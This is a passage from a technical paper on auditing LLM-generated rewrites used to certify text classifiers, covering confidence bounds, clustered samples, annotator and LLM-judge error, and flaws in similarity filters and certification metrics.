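Some tests do allow auditors to check the results at any time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is too high. Wealth starts at 1, rises slightly with each valid member and falls sharply with each invalid one. If the error rate is at or above the limit, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With Kotte's largest permitted bet and a limit of 1%, each valid member multiplies wealth by 1.005, so reaching 20 takes 601 members if none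 are invalid, compared with 299 for a fixed sample. An invalid member roughly halves the wealth, but the auditors can continue sampling.

### Several members from one source

The members of one set tend to be valid or invalid together. A generator that drops "are you one?" from one rewrite of the running example will probably drop it from others. Five members of that set therefore carry less information about the invalid fraction than five members from different sources.

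Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If each source contributes m members, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different sets) to 1 (all valid or all invalid), the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 60 sources, five members each, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 300 members provide about as much information as 136 independent ones. If none is invalid, the upper limit is about 2.2%, compared with 1.0% if all 300 were independent. This is an approximation, and a sample with no invalid members gives no information about ρ. In the worst case, ρ = 1, there are effectively 60 observations and the limit is 4.9%.

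Ignoring clustering can make intervals seriously unreliable. In Broska and Howes's application, a face recognition program identified politicians in television news, and people checked some of its output. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value less than 60% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to draw one member per source, as in step 3, which makes the Clopper–Pearson interval exact. This requires more labels, because annotators must also label the sources. Sampling 60 sources with five members each takes 360 labels, while sampling 300 sources with one member each takes 600. The second plan gives more information per label at ρ = 0.3 but less at ρ = 0.1. Casadio and colleagues drew their 50 robot rewrites from a pool of about 12,000 that contained at most five per source, so a sample like theirs would contain, on average, less than one pair from the same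 source.

An auditor who reads several members per source can treat each source's share of invalid members as one observation between 0 and 1. The Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to such shares, but Kotte gives two bounds that do. With 300 sources and no invalid members, the Hoeffding bound, which ignores how much the shares vary, gives an upper limit of 7.8% at 95% confidence. The empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, gives 2.9%. Both limits are well above the 1.0% obtained by reading one member per source, so the extra reading could weaken the claim. Both bounds also work if auditors average the annotators' votes instead of settling on one label.

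### When annotators make mistakes

All these bounds treat the human verdict as correct. When q is small, even a low rate of mistakes can overwhelm it. Let s be the probability that annotators flag an invalid member, and a the probability that they wrongly flag a valid one. The share of members that they flag is then on average

$$r = s\,q + a\,(1-q).$$

Suppose that the true invalid fraction q is 1%, and that annotators flag 90% of invalid members (s) and 3% of valid ones (a). Among 1,000 members, they flag 9 of the 10 invalid ones and about 30 of the 990 valid ones. They report an invalid fraction of 3.9%, nearly four times the true one, and about three quarters of the members they flag are valid.

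If s and a are known, solving the equation for q removes the bias. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$q = \frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

Here it gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 1%, which is correct. But if the auditor believes that a is 2%, the estimate is 2.1%, and if the auditor believes that a is 4%, the estimate is negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the uncorrected error depends on the true rate. With the values of s and a used here, the flagged share is too high when q is below 23% and too low when q is above it.

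*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this limit when it used an automatic judge with a 3.2% false-alarm rate to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. It set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judge's raw rate was below 3.2%. The 3.2% came from 94 pairs known to be dissimilar, so it corresponds to 3 mistakes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 in 94 runs from 0.7% to 9%.

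A confidence interval for q must include this uncertainty about s and a. Lee and colleagues give a formula for such an interval, and they run a small pilot before choosing how many known-valid and known-invalid items to collect. When invalid members are rare, nearly all of the collection effort should go into estimating the false-alarm rate. If q is near 1%, it takes about 1,500 members of known validity to reduce the standard error from the false-alarm rate alone to half a percentage point.

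It is usually easier to prevent annotators' mistakes than to correct for them. A majority vote of three annotators who err independently lowers a 3% false-alarm rate to 0.3% and raises a 90% detection rate to 97%. Experts can then reread the few flagged members and a random sample of the rest to look for misses. But a majority vote only reduces independent errors. If a text is ambiguous, the annotators may all misread it the same way, or disagree because it has no single correct label.

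### When annotators disagree for good reason

This second kind of disagreement reflects something about the task that averaging would hide, so it is better to report two intervals. The lenient interval counts a member as invalid only if it has a clear label that differs from the source's. The strict interval also counts members without a clear label. For Vicuna's medical rewrites, the second annotator's answers give a lenient upper limit of 5.8% (0 in 50) and a strict interval of 15% to 40% (13 in 50). Whoever writes the labelling instructions has to decide which rule applies.

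The choice of rule also matters for newer rewriters. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) had a language model paraphrase the explanations that another model gave for its answers, and people checked 50 of the paraphrases. They accepted 36 under a strict rule and 43 under a lenient one, which gives intervals of 16% to 42% and 6% to 27% for the share of bad paraphrases. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), people compared 60 rewrites with their originals and found 56 equivalent, 4 slightly different and none materially different. If only material differences count as bad, the upper bound on the bad share is 4.9%. If slight differences also count, the interval reaches 16%. People in these studies were not asked about labels for a classification task, so these figures are not estimates of q.

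### Sampling by type of rewrite

Invalid members are often concentrated in one kind of rewrite, and an audit can sample each kind separately. If kind h makes up a share w_h of the members and has invalid fraction q_h, the overall fraction is the weighted sum

$$q = \sum_h w_h\, q_h .$$

Casadio and colleagues' sample fits this plan well. Rules produced 11 of the 16 rewrites around each robot question and Vicuna produced 5, and the annotators read rewrites in the same proportions, 110 from rules and 50 from Vicuna. The counts can therefore be pooled. The first annotator rejected 11 of the 160 rewrites (6.9%) and the second rejected 17 (10.6%). These rates apply to the mixed set that the boxes enclose, while the 20% and 24% apply to Vicuna's rewrites alone.

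If the auditor samples one kind of member more heavily than its share of the set, the estimate has to weight each kind by that share. Suppose that long paraphrases make up a tenth of the members, and that annotators read 150 of them and 150 short edits. They find 15 invalid paraphrases and no invalid short edits. The raw rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%. To get a 95% upper limit, the auditor can bound each kind at 97.5% confidence, which gives 16% and 2.4%, and add them with the same weights. The total is 3.8%, more than half of which comes from the short edits, even though annotators found no invalid ones. Reading more paraphrases helps to find errors, but the auditor needs more labels for short edits to tighten the overall limit.

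A small sample from a stratum gives only a rough estimate of that stratum's error rate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* divided its 60 human checks among 12 combinations of condition and error type, with five rewrites in each. If a combination's five rewrites contained no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Help from a language-model judge

A language model can label 10,000 members for less than people charge to label a few hundred, so some studies use only a model for the check. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the only rater of 196 generated rewrites, and the study concluded that the rewrites preserved the user's intent. Applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to such counts would give an interval for how often the judge labels members invalid, which can differ from q, the fraction that are actually invalid. More labels from the same judge would narrow the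 interval without correcting that difference.

*Brittlebench* (2026) illustrates the danger of ignoring the judge's errors. Its judge found 5 failures in 2,400 rewrites, which gives a naive interval of 0.07% to 0.49%. The judge and the human annotators agreed on 94% of the items both rated. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no question, they disagreed on 6%, about thirty times the rate at which the judge reported failures. Nearly all of those disagreements would then be rewrites that people rejected and the judge accepted.

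An auditor also cannot assume that a judge overestimates the invalid fraction. *FaithformBench* (2026) reports that a panel of language models found 2.2% of its generated edits unsuitable. The panel had been stricter than a human reader in 7 of 9 disagreements, so the paper treats the 2.2% as an overestimate, if anything. But if the panel and the reader were equally likely to be stricter in each disagreement, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 18% of the time.

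Used together with human labels, a judge can make a small sample go further. The main method is prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large random sample, people label a small one, and the judge labels the small one too. The estimate is the judge's rate on the large sample, minus the average amount by which the judge overcounts on the small one:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (J_j - H_j),$$

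where J and H are 1 if the judge or the human verdict is "invalid" and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose that the judge flags 6% of 10,000 members. On 500 others it flags 30, and people reject 40. The judge therefore undercounts by 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 8%. On average this is right even for a bad judge, as long as both samples come from the same generator and the human labels are correct.

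In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which also applies to a judge, and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the data, so a less useful judge counts for less. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to a judge that detects 85% of invalid members and wrongly flags 3% of valid ones. It shows how many human labels would be needed, without a judge, to match the precision of 100 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels.

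| True invalid fraction | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 221 | 296 | 321 |
| 5% | 94 | 134 | 194 |
| 1% | 22 | 33 | 122 |

Judges help least with generators that produce few invalid rewrites, which are the ones developers would most like to certify. For a generator as poor as Vicuna, the judge makes each human label three times as informative. When only 1% of members are invalid, the first two methods are worse than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms outnumber the invalid members, and even the tuned version makes each label only a fifth more informative.

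Testing directly whether q is below a limit runs into the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on q into a limit on the judge's rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about s and a. For the judge in the table, a 5% limit on q becomes a 7.1% limit on the judge's rate. If people have labelled 300 members and found 15 invalid, the lowered limit is about 5.3%. The judge's rate meets it on average only if the true q is about 2.8% or less. With 300 human labels and no judge, the developer could make the same claim after finding up to 8 invalid members, or 2.7%, so the judge's 10,000 labels would have added almost nothing. The paper also derives the conditions under which human labels alone do better.

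Auditors also need to measure s and a again for each generator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. s − a was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Since the correction divides by s − a, a one-point error in the judge's rate becomes an error of more than ten points in the second case. When Fiedler reused one model's calibration for the other, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A judge's s and a may differ just as much between Vicuna's rewrites and a newer model's.

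The usual intervals for prediction-powered estimates rely on a normal approximation that needs large samples, and they are too narrow when errors are rare. Suppose that a judge flags 0.2% of 10,000 members, and people check 50 of them and agree with the judge every time. The formula then gives 0.2% with a margin of about 0.1 points, because it treats the disagreement rate as exactly zero. But 50 agreements are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 5.8%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found that intervals from a related method contained the true value far too rarely on a data set of rare events. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found a milder shortfall for PPI++ when there were few labels and the same labels were also used to set the judge's weight. A version that separated setting the weight from computing the estimate did better. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines a judge's predictions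 with the betting approach described above, which does not need the normal approximation.

A more cautious design uses the judge only to choose which members people read. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 members, each from a different source. People read all 400 and find 150 invalid, then read a random 600 of the 9,600 unflagged members and find none invalid. With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of the unflagged members (48) are invalid, so at most 198 of the 10,000 are, or 2.0%. The limit for q is slightly higher because the 10,000 are a sample. If people had instead read 1,000 members at random and found 15 invalid, the limit would have been 2.3%, so the gain is modest. However, a poor judge can loosen the limit but cannot make it invalid, because every verdict used to compute it comes from a person.

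## From an average rate to a claim about certificates

An audit bounds an average rate. For example, it might establish with 95% confidence that at most 1% of randomly drawn members are invalid. A certificate covers every member of S(x), including those that a random draw would almost never produce. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) defines two kinds of robustness that differ in the same way. The first requires the label to stay the same at every point of a region, and the second is the probability that it stays the same at a random point. If the label changes at one point in a billion, the region is not robust in the first sense, even though the probability is still almost 1.

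### How many sets are contaminated

Let q(x) be the probability that a random member of S(x) is invalid. The invalid fraction q is the average of q(x) over source texts. A clean set contributes 0 to this average and a contaminated set contributes at most 1, so

$$q \le c .$$

A lower limit on q is therefore also a lower limit on c, the contaminated share. By the first annotator's verdicts, 10 of 50 robot rewrites by Vicuna had the wrong label, and the lower end of the interval for that rate is 10.0%. At least 10.0% of the sets that Vicuna generated are then contaminated, so a perfect classifier could have certificates for at most 90% of them.

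An upper limit on q is not necessarily an upper limit on c. If every set has 1,000 equally likely members and exactly one is invalid, q is 0.1% but c is 100%.

The relation between q and c depends on the number of members N and on how the invalid ones cluster. If the members of a set are invalid independently of each other, each with probability q, then

$$c = 1 - (1-q)^N .$$

Clustering lowers c because it concentrates the invalid members in fewer sets. In the table, ρ again measures how alike the members of one set are. The column for ρ = 0.3 assumes that q(x) follows a beta distribution across sources, a standard model for proportions.

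| Invalid fraction q | Members per set | c if independent | c at ρ = 0.3 | c if each set is all valid or all invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 67% | 48% | 20% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 6% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 9% | 1% |

Better generators do not remove the problem if the sets are large. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 paraphrased a chatbot's answers, and a manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the meaning. That is a failure rate of 2.5%, although the check was for meaning, not a task label. If paraphrases failed independently at that rate, about 40% of sets of 20 would contain at least one that changed the meaning.

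For short lists, an upper limit on q also gives a useful limit on c. If a set has N equally likely members and at least one is invalid, then q(x) is at least 1/N, so c can be at most Nq. With five rewrites per source and a limit of 1% on q, at most 5% of the sets are contaminated, but with 100 rewrites the same limit on q allows c to be as high as 100%. Developers can also measure c directly by reading whole lists. If annotators read all five rewrites for each of 60 random sources and find no invalid ones, c is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. Neither method works for the output of a decoder over a ball of control vectors, or for a box in embedding space, because no one can read all the members.

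An upper limit on q also restricts how many sets can be badly contaminated. If a share s of the sets have an invalid fraction of t or more, those sets alone contribute at least s × t to the average, so

$$s \le \frac{q}{t} .$$

By Markov's inequality, if the average invalid fraction q is at most 1%, at most 10% of the sets can have an invalid fraction of 10% or more, and at most 2% can be at least half invalid. But every set could still have a few invalid members.

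### When someone chooses the rewrite

All these limits assume random draws, but *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the standard adversary as one who searches the whole perturbation set for the worst change. An invalid member with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn is as useful to this adversary as a common one.

Finding an invalid rewrite may not be hard. If q is 0.1%, an attacker who draws 2,995 rewrites from different sources has a 95% chance of getting at least one. If the sources are correctly labelled and certified, the attacker can identify errors by reading the rewrites, without running the classifier, because the classifier is guaranteed to get every invalid one wrong.

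A guided search can find members much rarer than these. Nazeri and colleagues asked a small language model for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted an answer as harmful if it named one of three tools. In one setting, random sampling found no harmful answers and showed only that their probability was at most 9.2%. With the same amount of generated text, a search that favoured promising continuations found harmful answers with a combined probability of at least 4 in 100 million. Someone could use a similar search to look for invalid rewrites, so a small q does not protect against people choosing them deliberately.

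### The error rate on certified texts

An audit can still support an exact statement about certificates. Take a source x that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate. As shown earlier, the classifier's errors on S(x) are then exactly the invalid members. Averaged over such sources, with x' a random member,

$$P\big(f(x') \ne O(x')\big) = q_{\text{cert}},$$

where q_cert is the invalid fraction among correctly labelled, certified sources. Members without a clear label again need a separate count. The auditors never have to run the classifier on the rewrites, and they can use the same human labels for several classifiers.

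A developer could measure this error rate without a certificate, by running the classifier on the audited rewrites and comparing its answers with the human labels. But the certificate also guarantees that an attacker limited to faithful rewrites from the set cannot cause an error, which a test on a few hundred random rewrites could not establish.

The audit should sample certified sources because their invalid fraction, q_cert, can be higher or lower than the overall fraction, q, and it is hard to predict which. If the classifier responds to changes of meaning, q_cert will tend to be lower than q. But if it ignores such changes, and certified texts are often a kind the generator handles badly, such as short questions, q_cert will be higher.

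If only an overall audit is available, certified accuracy A gives a cruder limit. The overall invalid fraction is a weighted average,

$$q = A\,q_{\text{cert}} + (1-A)\,q_{\text{rest}} \ge A\,q_{\text{cert}},$$

so an overall upper limit U implies that q_cert is at most U/A. In the worst case, all the invalid members belong to certified sources. With U = 1% and A = 85%, the limit is 1.2%, but with A = 20% it is 5%. For the Vicuna rewrites the method fails completely. The first annotator's upper limit was 33.7%, and Casadio and colleagues certified 15.92% of the boxes for their smallest embedding model after training on those boxes. Dividing gives 212%, so the human check sets no limit on the share of invalid rewrites in the certified boxes.

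Certified accuracy is also an estimate. If a classifier has correct certificates for 850 of 1,000 random test texts, the lower end of the interval for A is 82.6%, and the developer should divide by that. Both limits must then hold at once. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) handles a similar case by splitting the permitted error equally, so that two limits, each at 97.5% confidence, hold together with at least 95% confidence. Auditors who know which sources are certified do not need to divide. They can drop the other sources from the overall sample, which leaves a random sample of certified ones.

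### A claim that a developer could publish

Suppose that a developer certifies the robot filter over a list of 20 rewrites for each message. For a list this short, running the filter on all 20 is a proof. In a test on 1,000 messages, the filter labels 850 correctly and has certificates for them. The auditors then draw new messages until they have 600 that the filter certifies and for which its label matches the annotators' label. Three annotators label one random rewrite of each. They find 2 invalid rewrites and 9 with no clear label. The developer could publish this:

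> Of 1,000 messages drawn at random from the service's English-language log for October 2026, 850 have both a certificate and a correct label from the filter. For messages of this kind, the filter correctly labels every listed rewrite that keeps the message's correct label. For a random message of this kind and a random rewrite from its list, the probability that the filter's label is wrong is at most 1.2%, and the probability that the label is wrong or the rewrite has no clear label is at most 3.3%. Both limits hold together with 95% confidence. They apply to rewrites from the named model with the published prompt and settings, and they treat the majority label of three annotators under the published guide as correct. They do not apply to rewrites chosen deliberately or to texts outside the lists. Up to 24% of the lists may contain an invalid rewrite.

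The second sentence follows from the certificates and needs no confidence level. The 1.2% and 3.3% are Clopper–Pearson limits for 2 and 11 in 600, at 97.5% confidence each. For a list of 20, the limit on c is 20 times 1.2%, or 24%. Readers who see only the 1.2% might assume that nearly all the lists are clean.

The developer must also choose the filter and the generator before the audit. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) selects a prompt for a model that screens out attacks, and allows for the choice by dividing the permitted error by the number of prompts compared. If the developer had audited ten generators in the same way and published the best result, this correction would raise the limit supported by 2 in 600 to 1.7%.

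The claim starts with the 850 because an error limit means little without the share of cases it covers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a model answer only when its stated confidence is high enough to keep errors below a chosen limit. With a 20% limit, one model could answer 99.8% of the questions in a science set but only 43.6% in a set about common misconceptions.

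The limits also hold only for the population that the auditors sampled. When the same study took confidence thresholds from the science questions and applied them to the misconceptions, another model's error rate exceeded the limit by 29.6 points. A claim based on October's log may fail for messages from a new group of users.

### Certificates that promise a high share

Some certificates for language models are not meant to cover every input. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) bounds the probability that a model correctly answers a prompt drawn from a stated distribution. The bounds come from a confidence interval computed on a random sample of prompts.

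In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide a programming language for writing such distributions. In one test, they showed a vision-language model 200 simulated driving scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible. The right answer was always yes, because the simulator left the road clear. The interval for the rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. In other tests, such as those on harmful conversations, a program has to judge the model's output, and they note that the results are sensitive to the judge's accuracy.

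A share-based certificate over generated rewrites has a similar weakness if it uses the source's label as the right answer for every rewrite. Levy and colleagues, for example, replace words with near neighbours in an embedding space to make up to 1,000 versions of a sentence, and estimate the probability that the classifier's label stays the same. To turn such a result into a statement about correct answers, a developer has to add two error allowances. The classifier can be wrong on a rewrite x' only if it departs from the source's correct label or if that label no longer applies, so

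$$P\big(f(x') \ne O(x')\big) \le P\big(f(x') \ne O(x)\big) + P\big(O(x') \ne O(x)\big).$$

The statistical certificate bounds the first term, the share of rewrites that don't receive the source's correct label, and the audit bounds the second, the share that are invalid. If at least 95% of random rewrites receive the source's correct label and at most 2% are invalid, the classifier is right on at least 93% of them. The sum can overstate the error because an invalid rewrite on which the classifier correctly changes its label counts in both terms. If a source is correctly labelled and has a deterministic certificate, the first term is zero.

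Randomized smoothing falls between these cases. Its certificates cover every member, but each text has a small chance α of receiving a false one. On average, false certificates make up at most α/A of those given to correctly labelled texts, by the same division as before. With α = 5% and A = 85%, this can increase the possible error rate by as much as 5.9 percentage points, far more than the 1.2% in the published claim. With α = 0.1%, the increase is at most about 0.1 points.

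*BEAVER* (2025) combines proof and sampling much as a certificate with an audit does. A deterministic method decides whether a model's response to a given prompt is risky, and a Clopper–Pearson interval extends the result to a distribution of prompts. From 300 adversarial prompts about private information, the study concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of the five models tested. The second step uses no human labels, so it has only one error allowance.

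A share-based requirement is also fairer to good classifiers when sets are contaminated. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed training image classifiers to resist most changes instead of all of them, because worst-case training can be too conservative. Suppose that a text classifier passes on a source if it keeps the label on more than 90% of random members. A perfect classifier changes its label only on invalid members, so by Markov's inequality it passes on at least 90% of sources when q is 1%. If it had to keep the label on every one of 100 independent members, it could pass on only 37% of sources. However, the developer loses the guarantee for faithful rewrites, because the 10% tolerance also permits errors on valid members.

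### The embedding-error metric

When Casadio and colleagues looked for rewritten negative messages inside certified boxes, they used a metric that they call the embedding error. Let S₁, …, S_l be regions meant to contain only sentences of one class, and let V be a collection of embedded sentences from other classes. The embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one of them:

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\,[\,V \cap S_i \ne \emptyset\,],$$

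where the bracket counts 1 if the region contains a sentence from V and 0 otherwise. The highest result for any filter was the 3 boxes out of 3,400 mentioned earlier, or 0.09%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the effects do not seem severe in practice, though they warn that this may vary between applications.

The metric has the same form as the contaminated share c, which is at least q. Yet the first annotator rejected 6.9% of the mixed rewrites around robot questions, which suggests that at least about 7% of all the boxes are contaminated, nearly eighty times the reported figure. Dividing by the number of certified boxes instead gave 0.4%, which is still far below 7%.

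Most of the gap probably arises because V contains only rewrites of negative messages. Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation is a rewrite of a positive message, so it cannot appear in V, even if Casadio and colleagues used it to draw the box. A small box around a robot question rarely contains rewrites of unrelated negative messages, but it always contains any invalid rewrite of that question that was used to draw it.

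Such rewrites even count as successes under a companion metric, generalisability, which is the share of rewritten positive messages that fall inside certified boxes (higher is better). The filter with 15.92% of its boxes certified scored 19% (8,361 of 44,013). The total of 44,013 matches the number of rewrites used to build the boxes, and 12,223 of those came from Vicuna. If a fifth of Vicuna's rewrites are invalid and the certified boxes are typical, about 390 invalid rewrites lie inside them and raise the score. The same filter's embedding error comes from 72 rewritten negatives, all in a single box.

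Adding sentences to V can raise the embedding error but never lower it, so a low value shows only that these particular sentences are outside the boxes. The metric would come closer to measuring contamination if V also included positive-message rewrites that annotators had judged invalid, and if the denominator were the number of certified boxes whose rewrites the annotators had read.

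## Filtering the set and adding edits that must change the answer

A developer whose audit finds too many invalid rewrites can delete the suspicious ones before certifying the rest. This removes some guaranteed errors, but it also shrinks the set and doesn't test whether the classifier responds to a real change of meaning. To test that, the developer has to add a second set of edits, ones that must change the label.

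### Similarity cut-offs

The cheapest filter compares embeddings. If a and b are the embeddings of the source and the rewrite, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Casadio and colleagues kept only rewrites with a similarity above 0.6, then drew the boxes, trained the classifier and ran the verifier again.

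The filter kept 67% to 82% of Vicuna's robot rewrites, depending on the embedding model, and 91% to 93% of its medical rewrites. Casadio and colleagues concede that their human ratings hardly match these optimistic figures. The mismatch is clearest for the medical queries, where the two annotators placed only 74% and 70% of the rewrites in the upper half of the meaning scale. For the robot questions, the annotators' totals (74% and 76%) are close to the filter's, but the filter and the annotators may have rejected different rewrites.

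The totals allow a wide range of results. Suppose that 20% of Vicuna's robot rewrites are invalid, as the first annotator judged. With the smallest embedding model, the filter removes 33% of the rewrites. If these include all the invalid ones, all the remaining rewrites are valid. If they include none, 30% of the remaining rewrites are invalid. With the largest model, the filter removes only 18%, so at least 2% of the remaining rewrites are invalid.

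The filter also repeats the embedding's mistakes, because it passes any rewrite that the embedding wrongly places close to its source. Negation was one of the six kinds of word-level edit to the robot questions, and about 99% of all word-level rewrites passed, so unless negations were rare, the filter passed nearly all of them. This does little harm with the robot questions, since "Aren't you a robot?" needs the same answer as "Are you a robot?", but negating a sentence in a film review could reverse the correct label.

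With the smallest embedding model, filtering raised the share of certified boxes from 15.92% to 21.89% for robot questions and from 70.61% to 73.47% for medical queries. Much of this gain may come from the boxes shrinking. Removing the outlying rewrites reduces the boxes' volume by several orders of magnitude, and a smaller box is easier to certify whether or not the deleted rewrites were invalid. A deleted rewrite can also remain inside the box drawn around the others, in which case the certificate still covers it.

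Filtering hardly reduced the false alarms that followed training on the boxes. If half of the messages are robot questions, as assumed earlier, the false alarm rate fell from 66% to 58% with the largest embedding model and from 59% to 54% with the middle one, and stayed at 17% with the smallest. Either invalid rewrites were not the main cause of the false alarms, or the filter missed most of those rewrites.

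### Asking a model whether the meaning is the same

An entailment model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A developer can use one to require that the source and the rewrite each follow from the other, which should in principle catch a dropped "not". But the BERT model that Chen and colleagues trained conventionally on entailment kept its answer in 57% of their antonym attacks.

Even a perfect entailment check would test the meaning and not the label. It would reject harmless rewrites, such as the one about being contagious for years, and if the task depends on tone, it could accept a rewrite that should have a new label.

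In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) train guard models, which screen a chatbot's answers for harmful content, to give paraphrases the same score. One of their pairs changes the tone, turning "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country." Many people would call only the second sentence abusive. Training changed a guard model's safety scores for the two sentences from 0.50 and 0.02 to 0.19 and 0.06. The scores are more consistent, but if the first sentence is harmless, its score has become less accurate.

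Pinneri and Louizos use Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model from 2024, as their filter. It is prompted to output "yes" or "no" on whether two sentences mean the same thing. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted the 338 pairs with an average rating of 4 or more as equivalent. They also tried accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a high probability.

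The first four columns of the table show the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last three columns show what the same error rates would produce for 1,000 rewrites, 200 of which are invalid.

| Probability required | Pairs accepted | Accepted wrongly | Equivalent pairs accepted | Valid rewrites kept | Invalid rewrites kept | Invalid share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
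| 0.50 | 301 | 108 | 57% | 457 | 21 | 4.3% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 44 | 34% | 275 | 8 | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 10 | 15% | 116 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 0.98 | 24 | 2 | 7% | 52 | 0.4 | 0.7% |

If these rates carried over, even the mildest setting would cut the share of contaminated sets from 67% to about 10%, assuming five rewrites per source and independent errors. But the rates are probably too favourable, because many pairs in the benchmark differ plainly in meaning, whereas an invalid rewrite usually resembles its source. The bottom row is also based on only 24 accepted pairs, so the true rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from 1% to 27%. A current model would judge better at every setting, but its developer would still have to choose between keeping more valid rewrites and keeping fewer invalid ones.

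### What a strict filter loses

In the bottom row, the filter has removed 748 of the 800 valid rewrites, so the certificate does not cover them. The loss is unlikely to be random, because a similarity filter tends to discard the rewrites that share the fewest words with the source, which are the ones developers wanted a generator for. If only near-copies remain, a rule for typing errors and synonyms would have worked almost as well as the generator.

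The published evidence on which rewrites a similarity filter discards is poor. Casadio and colleagues measured what share of the source's words reappear in Vicuna's robot rewrites, and report an average of 28% before filtering and 64% after. These figures can't both describe the same collection, because the filter kept two thirds of the rewrites. If those averaged 64%, the overall average would be at least 43%, even if the discarded rewrites reused none of the source's words.

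Developers can also shrink the set without a filter by generating fewer rewrites, permitting only small edits or using a smaller radius around the source's embedding. These methods involve the same trade-off. Casadio and colleagues found that very small balls around an embedding are easy to verify but contain few embeddings of other sentences.

Filtering can therefore raise certified accuracy merely because the certificate covers fewer rewrites. To check for this, a developer needs to know what share of the valid rewrites the filter keeps. Annotators can estimate that share if they also label a random sample of the discarded rewrites.

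### A filter inside the proof

*CluCERT* uses similarity of meaning within the certification procedure. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 samples, each time replacing a random selection of these words with similar ones. It discards samples whose embeddings are too far from the original's, sorts the rest into clusters and uses only the largest cluster in the vote on the label. The idea is that faithful samples should cluster together while distorted ones scatter. The study reports no check of this against human judgements of meaning or label.

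With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, clustering raised the average certified radius from 1.51 to 1.58 words on film reviews, from 3.38 to 3.51 on news and from 1.05 to 1.16 on mathematical word problems. But clustering filters only the samples used in the vote, not S(x). S(x) still contains every text that differs from the shortened original in up to a given number of words, whatever the new words are.

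Suppose that each sample leaves 3 of 10 words untouched, so a word that an attacker changes survives in 30% of the samples. In the worst case, the leading label loses 30 points and the runner-up gains 30, so a certificate for one changed word needs a lead of more than 60 points. If clustering, a filter meant to preserve meaning, raises the lead from 58 to 64 points, the text becomes certified at a radius of 1. The certified set then includes invalid members, such as the version in which "bad" replaces "good".

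The proof also has two gaps. First, it assumes that the original and altered texts produce identical samples once the program hides the changed word, but the samples can still differ because the program replaces the hidden word with one of its synonyms. Second, the bound applies to the vote before clustering. Whether a sample ends up in the largest cluster depends on all the other samples, so a single changed word might shift the filtered vote by more than the bound allows. These gaps leave even the claim that the label stays constant in doubt.

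### Choosing among ten cut-offs

Every filter needs a cut-off, and developers will want to choose it using labelled rewrites. Trying several cut-offs makes it more likely that an inadequate filter will pass an audit by luck. Suppose ten filters all leave slightly too many invalid rewrites, and each has a separate audit with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer can audit the chosen filter again on new rewrites, or allow for all ten attempts in the first audit.

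*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* takes the second course to select a prompt for a model that blocks attacks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a list of N candidates, using training data only.
2. On separate labelled data, compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each candidate's rate of missed attacks, with an error allowance of δ/N instead of δ.
3. Discard every candidate whose upper limit is above the permitted rate.
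4. From the rest, choose the one that lets through the most harmless messages.

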